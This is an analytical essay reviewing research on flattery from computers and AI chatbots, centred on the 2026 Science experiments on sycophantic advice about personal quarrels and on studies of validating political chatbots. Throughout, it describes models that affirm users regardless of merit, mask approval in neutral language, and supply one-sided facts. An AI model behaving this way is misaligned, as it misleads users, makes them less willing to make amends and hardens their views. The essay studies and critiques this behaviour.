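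The prediction also assumes that users will initially discount the flattery. Readers discounted the store's flattery because its motive was obvious, but a machine's motive may not be. In five studies of service robots, *Machine talk* found that consumers saw no motive behind what the robots said and were more receptive to flattery from them than from people. If users treat chatbots the same way, many will not discount the flattery even at first, and it could sway them without any loss of trust.

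## What changes when the flatterer is a machine

The best-known experiment on how users respond to praise from a computer is thirteen years older than the clothing-store experiments and much smaller than one would expect from its reputation.

### Praise that participants knew was random

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task and gave each person one of three kinds of feedback. Some received praise the researchers had described as sincere. Others received equally warm praise after learning that it was unrelated to their performance, which Fogg and Nass counted as flattery. The rest received generic feedback.

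The flattered participants reported better moods than the generic-feedback group and rated their own performance, the interaction and the computer more highly. Their answers were similar to those of participants who believed the praise they received was sincere. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a later book by Nass and Yen, describes an experiment with the same comparison and adds that people considered the flattering computer as smart as the accurate one, although the researchers had told them that it had no way of evaluating their work.

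The 1997 experiment could not show whether users would recognise flattery unaided, because the researchers told participants that the praise was empty. But it suggests that praise can affect users even when they know this. Participants did not visibly discount the computer, and the praise improved their opinion of their own performance. People who read the clothing store's praise were warier, at least at first. This may have been because the store wanted their money, whereas the experiment's participants knew only that the praise was uninformative and had no reason to suspect a motive behind it.

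If the three groups were about equal in size, each had 13 or 14 people. With groups that small, a difference between two of them is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.8 standard deviations. The average effect of praise in Gordon's meta-analysis of human ingratiation was 0.31, and an experiment of this size would detect an effect that small only about one time in eight. The differences that reached significance are therefore probably overestimates.

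The experiment is good evidence that people can enjoy a computer's praise even when they know it is random. It is much weaker evidence that flattery works as well as sincere praise, because a 95% confidence interval for the difference between those two groups would extend about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Knowing that the praise was random could have removed a good part of its effect without the researchers detecting it.

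Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from humans, but their experiment had no human flatterer and they relied on earlier psychology research for the comparison. Johnson and Gardner (2007) explain in *The media equation and team formation* that this comparison cannot establish equivalence because the older studies used different people, tasks and measures. A proper test would have all participants follow the same procedure at a screen, with some believing they were dealing with a person and others a computer.

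### Later tests with computers

In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (Lee, 2008), participants played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Some players got purely factual feedback, while others also got compliments on their performance. Flattery improved only women's impressions of the computer, and only when the computer used text with a cartoon character rather than synthetic speech. Flattery also made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions.

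Some of Lee's players thought better of the computer when it flattered them, but flattery still reduced its influence. This is nearly the opposite of the dual-attitudes account's prediction that users will think less of an AI assistant that flatters them and be swayed anyway. The difference may lie in what the compliment was about. A player can enjoy hearing that she is clever and still reject the computer's answer about the longest river in Asia. Someone who asks whether he treated his sister fairly can't separate the two so easily, because being told that he did is both the compliment and the advice. This explanation is an inference from the design of the game, which offered no personal advice.

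In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, Mishra (2006) studied what people infer from praise. He repeated a 1986 study by Meyer, Mittag and Engler, using computers instead of human evaluators to praise or criticise people's work. Praise from another person can be insulting. A teacher who congratulates a teenager on adding seven and five seems to have expected very little of him, while a teacher who is annoyed when he fails a hard problem seems to think he could have solved it.

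Mishra's participants took the computer's feedback at "face value" instead of reasoning this way about it, and they preferred praise to criticism even when the praise was for an easy task. In a later essay, *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) called this a kind of "proto-sycophantic relationship" and connected it with the sycophancy of current AI systems.

The result is relevant to flattery because seeing through a compliment requires asking the teenager's question: why would anyone say that to me? People who don't ask it of a computer will miss a condescending compliment, and probably a manipulative one too. But Mishra's comparison has the weakness that Johnson and Gardner describe, since his human results came from other people twenty years earlier. His computers also used very basic text interfaces, and few people would wonder what such a program thought of them. The question may seem natural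 again to someone who has spent an hour discussing their marriage with a chatbot.

In 2004, Johnson, Gardner and Wiles tested flattery from a computer and found that only experienced computer users reacted to it as people react to human flattery. These users tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth, felt better for the praise and rated the computer's performance more highly. Yet when Johnson and Gardner informally surveyed computer users, most expected experienced users to be less inclined to treat a computer as a person.

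Johnson and Gardner suggest that practice makes using a computer automatic, so experienced users pay less attention and respond out of habit to anything that resembles conversation. They call this mindlessness. It would explain why participants in such studies, when asked later, firmly deny that they would ever treat a computer socially.

Experienced users can also be critical of a computer. In Johnson and Gardner's later study of 60 students, experienced students who had a computer as a teammate rated its information lower and moved further from its suggestions than experienced students without a computer teammate. They seem to have treated it like a disappointing colleague. This pattern appeared only after the researchers split the students by experience, which left about 30 in each half, and they acknowledge that little evidence links experience to social responses. Skill with the office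 computers of 2004 is also a poor guide to how regular chatbot users react to a chatbot's praise.

### Missing cues of insincerity

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper on AI sycophancy, defines sycophancy between people by slavishness and an instrumental orientation, meaning that the sycophant wants something. A chatbot can easily appear slavish, but it is harder to see what it could want, since it has no career and won't ask for favors.

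The company that runs a chatbot usually wants a subscription or another visit, so a user could trace the chatbot's flattery to the company's motive. Fogg (1998) argued in *Persuasive Computers* that computers can inherit intentions, but users seem not to look for those intentions. Johnson and Gardner report that the great majority of participants in studies of social responses to computers had no programmer or other human in mind, and that people behaved differently when they thought they were dealing with a programmer through the machine. Similarly, *Machine talk* found that consumers saw no motive behind what service robots said. The laboratory computers were not used to sell anything, however, so it is an inference that paying users of a commercial chatbot also overlook the company.

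Another cue is how a flatterer treats other people. The slime effect depends on seeing someone please superiors and mistreat subordinates. Users can't see a chatbot do this, because it flatters everyone who asks and each user sees only their own conversation. Mishra points out in his 2024 essay that newspaper readers all see the same article and can discuss it, while chatbot users have no shared experience to compare.

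Two flatmates arguing over the washing-up might each describe the row to the same chatbot, and each might get a reply saying the other was being unreasonable. If they compared the replies, both would see at once that the approval was worthless, but most people in a quarrel don't do this. A user can make a similar check alone by describing the row again from the other person's side, though he would only think of it if he already suspected the chatbot.

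A machine may also seem impartial, which could matter a great deal. Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that flattery deprives people of the truth, and that this might have a particular impact when it comes from a computer. This is his argument, not a research finding.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that he was in the right in a quarrel, and then hears from an adviser that he was. How far this should move him depends on how often the adviser would have approved if he had been in the wrong:

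| Adviser | Approves if he was right | Approves if he was wrong | His estimate should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal friend | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Impartial judge | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| Sycophantic chatbot | 95% | 90% | 41% |

The chatbot's approval should raise the user's estimate by about one percentage point, but he will raise it by 35 if he mistakes the chatbot for an impartial judge. He can make this mistake without believing that the chatbot likes him or has any motive. Most people would allow for a friend's loyalty without thinking about it. Fogg and Nass's results suggest that correcting the mistake may not be enough, since their participants knew that the praise was unrelated to their work and still thought better of their performance.

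Two of the explanations Vonk considered for targets' kinder judgements, the wish to be liked and limited attention, should matter less when the flatterer is a machine. People seem to care less about being liked by a computer. Johnson and Gardner describe an experiment by Morkes, Kernal and Nass in which participants found a conversation partner equally likeable whether they thought it was a person or a computer, but laughed more and made more sociable comments if they thought it was a person. Chatbot users can also take time to reread a reply, which they cannot do with a spoken remark. The wish to think well of oneself does not depend on who is speaking, so if Vonk was right to favour that explanation, users should be about as charitable to a chatbot as to a person. None of these experiments directly compared the explanations for machines.

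### Whether praise is empty when nobody stands behind it

The opposite prediction is that people will find a machine's praise hollow. A compliment from a friend is welcome partly because it shows that the friend thinks well of you. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that feeling, caring and investing in a relationship make social support effective, and that people perceive AI as incapable of all three. They also describe the evidence as conflicting, since people find AI's social behaviour unfulfilling in some studies and respond to it meaningfully in others.

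The prediction may be right about how much people value the praise but wrong about how much the praise persuades them. People can believe a source that has no feelings about them, as they do when they read their weight on a bathroom scale. Researchers can test the two separately by changing only what participants believe about who wrote a message.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) used an experiment and a follow-up study to separate the effect of a reply's actual source from that of the source its recipient presumed. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, and the AI was better at detecting emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI.

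These two effects roughly cancelled out. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people who knew the true source felt equally heard by AI and by humans. This comparison is the most relevant one for users of AI assistants, because they always know they are talking to a machine. Knowing this makes them value the reply less, but on these results they still feel about as well understood as they would by the people who wrote the human replies.

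Other researchers have found the same penalty. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled each one as human or AI. Participants rated the replies labelled human as more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI for editing. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as slightly less empathic (d = 0.27) and slightly less reliable (d = 0.28) when they believed it came from AI. The lower reliability rating is a problem for the comparison with bathroom scales, because it means people doubted the machine's judgement as well as its warmth.

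In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and asked how much they supported the policy before and after reading it. They randomly attributed the message to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or no one.

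The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Participants who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (95% CI, 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (95% CI, 1.73 less to 1.96 more). Neither difference was statistically significant, though 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

At the upper end of the interval, the AI label would have reduced the average shift by 2.89 points, or about 30%, so it did not remove most of the persuasion but may have removed some. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had not believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance. Older participants also moved less if they thought an AI rather than a person had written the message.

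Cheng and colleagues measured trust and influence in the same people, using advice on personal conflicts, and found that an AI label lowered trust but not influence. This is better evidence that a label can make people value a message less without making it less persuasive than a comparison of the two papers, which tested very different messages. Participants in the policy experiment also judged the message equally accurate under every label, so the label changed neither their opinion of the message nor its influence.

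AI labels do reduce belief in some other kinds of content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found in two experiments with 4,976 people that the label made headlines seem less accurate, whether true or false. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another.

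A headline and a photograph contain no argument, so readers have to rely on the source. The policy messages contained evidence and reasons that readers could weigh regardless of who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that their label described the AI as an expert and that their data reflect attitudes in 2024.

Evidence from outside these experiments is mixed. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human communicators were equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of 554 people who discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversation weakened their belief in the theories,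 more so if they thought they were talking to a human.

None of these label experiments used flattery, so applying their results to sycophantic chatbots requires an inference. A reply such as "You did what's right for you" is like a headline in that it gives a verdict without reasons. If knowing that AI wrote something protects people mainly when they have to rely on its source, it should protect them most against bare approval like this. It should protect them less against a chatbot that spends four paragraphs explaining why they had every right to be angry, because they can agree with the explanation without caring much who wrote it.

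## Advice on personal conflicts: the 2026 Science experiments

Earlier researchers had tested AI labels without flattery, and computers that flattered users but gave no personal advice. Cheng and colleagues combined labels, flattery and advice in experiments about quarrels, where people strongly want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

The researchers first measured how often AI models take the user's side. On general advice questions, people approved of what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the 11 models tested did so about 48 percentage points more often. On forum posts where readers had condemned the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

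Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested what this kind of approval does to the person who gets it.

### Two sets of written dilemmas and a live chat

In the first two experiments, participants read a forum post, imagined having written it, and then read a single reply. Cheng and colleagues picked four posts for which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had said the poster was not. In one post, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house and tells his family that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the day.

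Some participants read a reply that cleared the man and told him he shouldn't feel guilty for celebrating. Others read that he had shown "a lack of consideration" and could have told his parents privately at a better time. The approving reply was GPT-4o's original answer. For the critical one, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite that answer to follow the arguments of a forum member who had condemned the man. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the story and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

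Each of these two experiments also varied something besides the verdict:

- The style experiment (study 2a, 804 people) used both plain and warm wording. A warm reply might open with "Hey there" and sound like a close friend.
- The source experiment (study 2b, 801 people) used only the plain replies, and told some participants that the reply came from another person and the rest that it came from an AI. AI had in fact written all of them.

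In the live chat (study 3, 800 people), participants talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns about a real quarrel of their own. To qualify, they had to remember a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. Hidden instructions required one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to be polite and empathetic, and neither could suggest an apology unless the user asked about one.

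The approving version expressed approval as often as leading commercial chatbots did at the time, so the critical version was the unusual one.

The AI's approval was also less clearly undeserved in the live chat than in the written dilemmas. The forum had condemned all four posters in the dilemmas, so approving of them went against a clear human consensus. For the live chat, the researchers looked for quarrels in which either side might have a case. Some participants probably had behaved well and deserved the approval, although the AI would have given it even if they had not.

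### Effects on judgement and on making amends

Participants who received approving replies from the AI thought they had behaved better and were less willing to make amends than those who received disapproving replies. The table gives the estimated difference between the two groups in points, with 95% confidence intervals. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. The figures for the style experiment are for plainly worded replies.

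| Measure | Style experiment | Source experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in capability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
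| Trust in integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In percentage terms, flattered participants felt 62% more in the right in the style experiment, 43% more in the source experiment and 25% more in the live chat. Their willingness to make amends was 28%, 21% and 10% lower. These percentages imply roughly where each group ended up on the seven-point scale of rightness:

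| Experiment | Average after criticism | Average after flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Source | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Live chat | 4.2 | 5.2 |

The flattered groups rated themselves nearly the same in each experiment. The effect was smaller in the live chat because the criticized group rated themselves higher there, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4. People may concede less when the criticized conduct is really their own. But the remembered quarrels were also more ambiguous than the forum posts, which could produce the same pattern.

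Judging by the width of the intervals, the live-chat difference in feeling right was about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium effect, and the difference in willingness to make amends was a little under 0.3. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen flattered participant would feel more in the right than a randomly chosen criticised one about two times in three. Cheng and colleagues suggest that almost anyone can be susceptible, because the effects persisted after they controlled for age, personality and attitudes to AI. Average effects can't establish this, because some participants may have been barely affected. The flattered group in the live chat was also still, on average, slightly more willing than unwilling to make amends.

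The messages that participants wrote to the injured party in the written-dilemma experiments come closest to measuring behaviour. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. So the flattery affected what people wrote as well as their ratings. But the recipient was fictional, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the messages partly repeat the ratings.

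It is also doubtful whether participants in the written dilemmas were really targets of flattery. They read praise for a stranger's behaviour while pretending it was their own, so they had less reason to want to believe it. If the effect came mainly from the wish to think well of oneself, it should have been weaker for them than for people discussing their own lives. It was stronger, so much of it was probably ordinary persuasion by a confident verdict, with reasons, on a family dispute they had just read about. The live chat is therefore the better guide to how flattery affects its targets, even though its effects were smaller.

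### More trust in the flatterer

On average, participants did not discount the flattering AI's advice. They rated its answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and had more trust in both its competence and its honesty. In the style experiment and the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

In the live chat, each of these differences is about 0.3 standard deviations. That is close to the average effect of praise in Gordon's meta-analysis of human ingratiation, although the comparison is loose because Cheng and colleagues compared the flatterer with a critic. Judging by the reported percentages, people still rated the critic's answers about 5 out of 7 for quality.

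Flattery raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points in the plain style but by almost nothing in the warm style. The difference was 0.57 points, though its interval runs from 1.14 points down to about zero. Participants may have found gushing approval a little suspect, or the warm critic may have seemed more trustworthy because it claimed to be honest "as a friend would". Warm wording had no significant effect on how right participants felt, on their willingness to make amends, or on how much flattery changed either.

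Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that tone made no difference to the results. "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions," she said, according to Fortune (2026). If she is right, a developer who only makes a chatbot sound less gushing will leave most of its influence in place.

### Whether participants recognised the flattery

Higher trust could mean that participants failed to notice the flattery, or that they noticed and didn't mind. The experiments do not distinguish these possibilities well, because none of the main ratings measured whether participants found the reply flattering. The evidence on whether they noticed comes from their own descriptions of the AI and, in the source experiment, from their ratings of how objective the adviser was.

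*AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Stanford's account of the research, reports that participants called the flattering and the critical AI objective at the same rate, and suggests that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The evidence seems to be a count of written comments. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues searched participants' reflections for any mention of the AI being objective, fair or unbiased. Such mentions appeared in 7% of reflections on the flattering AI and 8% of those on the critical AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

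About one flattered participant in fourteen wrote comments that showed they had missed the flattery. They described the AI as "fair", praised its "honest assessment" or said its guidance was free from bias. The others may have thought the AI was impartial, noticed that it was flattering them, or never considered whether it was impartial. Cheng and colleagues call the count a limited exploratory analysis because it misses anyone who had an opinion about the AI's objectivity but didn't write it down.

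The critical AI was also biased, since it had been instructed to disapprove before the user typed anything. Participants who called it objective were therefore as mistaken as those who called the flattering AI objective. The equal rates suggest that people have a general difficulty spotting an adviser's bias from one conversation, rather than a particular difficulty spotting flattery. A man who tells an AI that he left his sister out of a party, and hears that he was right, doesn't know what it would have said if he had been wrong.

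Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, told Stanford that users know that models flatter, but do not know that flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". This is consistent with the comments about fairness, since someone may know that chatbots flatter people and still think that a particular answer, about a quarrel in which they did have a point, was fair.

Stanford offers another reason why users might not notice flattery. The models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. When one user asked about having pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model answered that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. This may well explain why flattery from commercial chatbots is hard to spot, but it explains less about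 the written dilemmas, where a flattering reply could begin by explicitly telling the participant that they were not in the wrong.

In the source experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser more objective, with an extra 0.72-point rise in feeling right and a further 0.52-point drop in willingness to make amends. This suggests that a user who recognises an adviser's partiality might be partly protected.

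But the researchers did not randomly assign people to see the adviser as objective, so the cause could run the other way. People may call a reply objective because it convinced them. A proper test would change how objective the adviser seems while keeping its words the same.

### A label that lowered trust but not influence

The source experiment also comes close to the fair comparison of machine and human flatterers that Johnson and Gardner found missing from earlier research, because everyone read the same replies in the same setting and only the stated author changed.

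Participants rated a reply lower on every measure when they believed an AI had written it. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.64 points for quality, 0.56 for trust in capability, 1.09 for trust in integrity and 0.67 for likelihood of returning. Flattery raised trust in integrity by 0.68 points, a smaller effect than the label's.

The label had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not significantly change flattery's effect on either. This evidence suggests that people who know a reply is from an AI trust it less but are swayed about as much as they would be by the same words from a human stranger.

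The wording of the trust questions may be one reason. Cheng and colleagues measured trust in integrity by asking whether the adviser was moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it had integrity and goodwill. A person can deny that a machine has goodwill and still think it judged a quarrel correctly. This would explain why the label reduced trust in integrity about twice as much as trust in capability. It can't be the whole explanation, because participants also thought the AI's reply was worse, and a worse reply would presumably persuade less.

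The replies also gave reasons. For example, the man who announced the pregnancy read that he had tried to be careful about his sister-in-law's loss and had acted as cautiously as he could. Readers could weigh such reasons without relying on their author, as in the experiment with policy messages.

The word "AI" made participants less trusting but no less influenced. This resembles what the dual-attitudes account predicts for AI, but participants were not discounting the flattery, because their trust did not fall as a result of noticing it.

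The label disclosing AI authorship was also a weak attempt to protect users. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that attempts to counteract the effect "failed entirely", citing the machine-like tone and the disclosure of AI authorship. But ChatGPT users already know they are talking to an AI, so the disclosure only told participants what users normally know. Researchers have since tested a label that discloses the flattery itself.

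"Entirely" is also too strong for the data. With about 200 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in the effect of flattery. If the AI label had reduced flattery's influence on how right people felt by 30%, the researchers would have had only about an even chance of getting a significant result. They can rule out that the label removed most of this influence, but not that it reduced it somewhat.

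### The missing neutral adviser

The main objection to all three experiments is that they had no neutral adviser. The comparison AI told participants that they had behaved badly, and in the live chat it did so regardless of what they had done. Its criticism therefore contributed to every difference between the groups.

In the live chat, participants rated how right they were at about 5.2 out of 7 after flattery and about 4.2 after criticism. These averages don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. If participants would have given a rating of 4.3 without any advice, flattery caused nearly all of the difference. If they would have given 5.1, flattery changed almost nothing, and the experiment mainly shows that criticism makes people reconsider.

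The ratings of the AI have the same problem. Participants may have rated the sycophantic AI up or the critical one down, and people tend to resent a stranger who tells them they were wrong. The experiments show that users prefer a sycophantic AI to one that takes the other side, but users might like a balanced AI just as much as the sycophantic one.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They explain that when they tried out neutral replies, readers often took them as implicit approval. If a user asks whether he was wrong to leave his brother's wedding early and the chatbot answers with three tips for a calm phone call, he may well conclude that leaving was fine. A neutral group would then have received mild flattery too, and comparing against it would have understated flattery's effect.

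Even trained readers found the AI replies hard to classify. When Cheng and colleagues had two annotators sort them into disapproval, explicit approval, implicit approval and neutral, the two agreed on only 49%. Their agreement was 84% for disapproval versus explicit approval.

This is a good reason not to rely on a neutral reply, but the researchers could have measured a baseline in other ways. They could have asked a third group to rate their own conduct without any advice, or asked participants in the live chat how right they felt before the conversation as well as after it. Neither method requires a reply that everyone reads as neutral.

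How much the objection matters depends on the claim. In the written dilemmas, the critical reply matched the forum's verdict, so the comparison shows what people lose when an AI flatters them instead of giving the answer most readers would have given. That is a reasonable standard for an adviser, and the loss was large. The experiments are much weaker evidence that people fail to resist flattery, meaning that it moves them from the view they would otherwise have held. Participants clearly did not ignore the AI, but these results don't show how strongly they would have believed they were in the right without it.

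### Limits, and the exchange in *Science*

Apart from the written messages, the experiments measured only intentions. The researchers did not check whether participants in the live chat later rang the friend or partner they had quarrelled with. For ethical reasons, they finished by telling participants that the AI's stance had been assigned for the experiment and was not a real judgement of them, which would have interfered with any later measurement of their behaviour. Participants also gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

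All participants lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, and their average age was about 38. Cheng and colleagues warn that the results probably reflect American norms. An AI's verdict on who was right might have less effect on whether people apologise in places where anyone who causes offence is expected to, regardless of fault. The researchers also kept to fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so the results may not apply to a divorce or an inheritance dispute.

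In July 2026, *Science* published a letter about the research, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal link between how developers tune a model and how its users behave, but questioned the human standard used for the prevalence figures, because popular forum comments and expert answers may not reflect how people treat each other in everyday life. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng as writing that humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically".

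The criticism is fair, because a stranger who comments on a forum about bad behaviour loses nothing by being blunt, while a friend has a friendship to protect. If friends approve of each other's conduct as often as chatbots do, then AI models are more sycophantic than strangers but perhaps not more than the people users would otherwise have asked. The criticism does not apply to the three experiments, though, because there the researchers compared one AI reply with another.

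In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the right human standard depends on the AI's role. People use the same system as an adviser, a neutral outside opinion, an editor and an assistant, and they expect different amounts of agreement in each role. The researchers had chosen judges with no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as external and objective. They said it was still an open question whether a comparison with close friends would widen or narrow the gap.

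Even if friends flattered as much as chatbots do, their flattery could affect people differently, because people who take a friend's loyalty into account may still see a chatbot as a neutral outsider.

Meng also warned that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use, which could put people off. Psychologist Anat Perry, who wrote the accompanying commentary in *Science*, *In defense of social friction* (2026), told Scientific American that friction with other people "doesn't make us feel good" but that "we learn from it."

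The style experiment gives some hope that an AI can disagree without seeming uncaring. When both AIs used warm language, participants trusted the critic's integrity almost as much as the flatterer's. But this is only one measure of trust, its confidence interval is wide, and the participants were imagining somebody else's quarrel. The experiment needs repeating with users who are criticized themselves.

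## Conversations about politics, policy and oneself

The conflict experiments compared a flattering AI with a critical one, so they could not show how much flattery alone influenced people. Researchers who study political conversations have come closer to measuring this by asking people for their opinions before and after a chat and adding a control group that chatted about something else.

### Three experiments on political opinions

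*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. In January, Hedrih (2026) warned in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the preprint had not yet been peer reviewed and might change.

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and how certain they were of their view. They then had a short conversation with GPT-4o in one of four versions, and gave the same ratings again:

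- a validating chatbot, with instructions to affirm the participant's perspective;
- a disagreeing chatbot, with instructions to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives;
- an unprompted chatbot, with no special instructions;
- a control chatbot, which talked about owning cats and dogs.

The second experiment (1,019 people) repeated this with GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third (1,183 people) used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Each sample had roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

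The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme (further from neutral) and made people more certain of them. The disagreeing chatbots did the opposite. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that validation raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while disagreement lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group.

These changes are small. On a 100-point scale, someone who supported gun control at 80 would end up at about 83. The AI-written messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested moved support more than three times as far, but for policies that few people have thought much about. Most Americans have heard the arguments about guns and abortion many times, and someone who already holds a strong view has little room to become more extreme.

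The control group lets us separate the effect of validation from that of disagreement, which was impossible for the quarrels. If both extremity figures are differences from the control group, the validating and disagreeing chatbots differed by about 5 points, and validation accounted for a little over half of that. If the same proportion held for quarrels, flattery would account for just over half of the one-point difference in how right people felt in the live chat, and criticism for the rest. Politics may not be a good guide to quarrels, but this is some reason to doubt that criticism produced the whole difference.

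People who discussed gun control with unprompted GPT-4o were not significantly more extreme afterward than people who discussed pets, a result the researchers had not predicted. Only the version instructed to validate its users significantly increased extremity.

Participants consistently preferred the validating chatbots to the disagreeing ones, and chose to interact with them. Validating chatbots also led participants to rate themselves higher against the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This differs from a shift in views on gun control, because a conversation about firearms gives a person no evidence of how empathetic she is beyond a chatbot's approval of her opinions. The higher self-ratings fit Vonk's self-enhancement account of flattery, though a better mood might explain part of them.

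### Bias that people see only when it opposes them

Rathje and colleagues also found that participants viewed the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Both kinds had instructions to take a side before the participant typed anything, so participants missed the bias only in the validating ones.

They could therefore detect an adviser's bias in a single short conversation, provided it was against them. In the study of advice on quarrels, by contrast, people described flattering and critical AIs as objective about equally often. The difference may be due to the method, since Cheng and colleagues counted spontaneous comments instead of asking directly. The subject may also matter, because people expect political sources to be slanted and may watch for it, whereas someone asking about a row with a flatmate probably isn't looking for bias.

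The asymmetry looks like vanity, but some of it could come from ordinary reasoning. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that gun control is right, and thinks a chatbot is as likely to be fair as biased. She assumes that a fair chatbot would side with whoever is correct, so she expects it to agree with her 80% of the time. What she should conclude from its answer depends on the kind of bias she has in mind:

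| Bias she has in mind | Chance that the chatbot is fair if it agrees with her | Chance that it is fair if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed political slant, equally likely to be for or against her view | 62% | 29% |
| Agreeing with every user | 44% | 100% |

A user who is thinking of political slant should trust the chatbot more when it agrees with her. If she is thinking of flattery, she should trust it more when it disagrees, because a flatterer would not have contradicted her. The participants' answers fit the first case. They seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a newspaper, which has the same slant for all its readers, and overlooked the possibility that the chatbot was matching its opinions to theirs.

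A participant might notice that the chatbot had agreed with everything she said and still rate it unbiased, because "biased" in a conversation about abortion usually means partisan. The rating is good evidence that people did not discount the validating chatbot for partiality, but weaker evidence that they failed to recognise flattery.

If people are reasoning from confidence in their own views, the asymmetry should be large among those who were very certain at the start and almost vanish among those who were undecided. If they enjoy being agreed with, it should remain even when they are unsure. Participants rated their certainty before the conversation, so researchers could use the same data to compare the two explanations.

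### What pleased people and what moved them

A sycophantic political chatbot tells the user that her view is thoughtful and supplies facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated these two behaviors in their third experiment. Some participants talked to a validating chatbot that gave facts, and others talked to one that gave none. The researchers divided the disagreeing chatbot in the same way.

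The validating chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing one when both gave facts. Iyer reports no difference between the two when neither gave facts. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, and that validation drove enjoyment.

This result suggests that recognising flattery may not protect users from being swayed by a chatbot. Validation is the part that sounds like flattery. A user can dismiss "That's a really thoughtful position", and may or may not like the chatbot less for it, but that sentence probably wouldn't have changed his mind. The next paragraph might give four statistics supporting his view. All of them may be true, and none of them shows that the chatbot has left out four against it.

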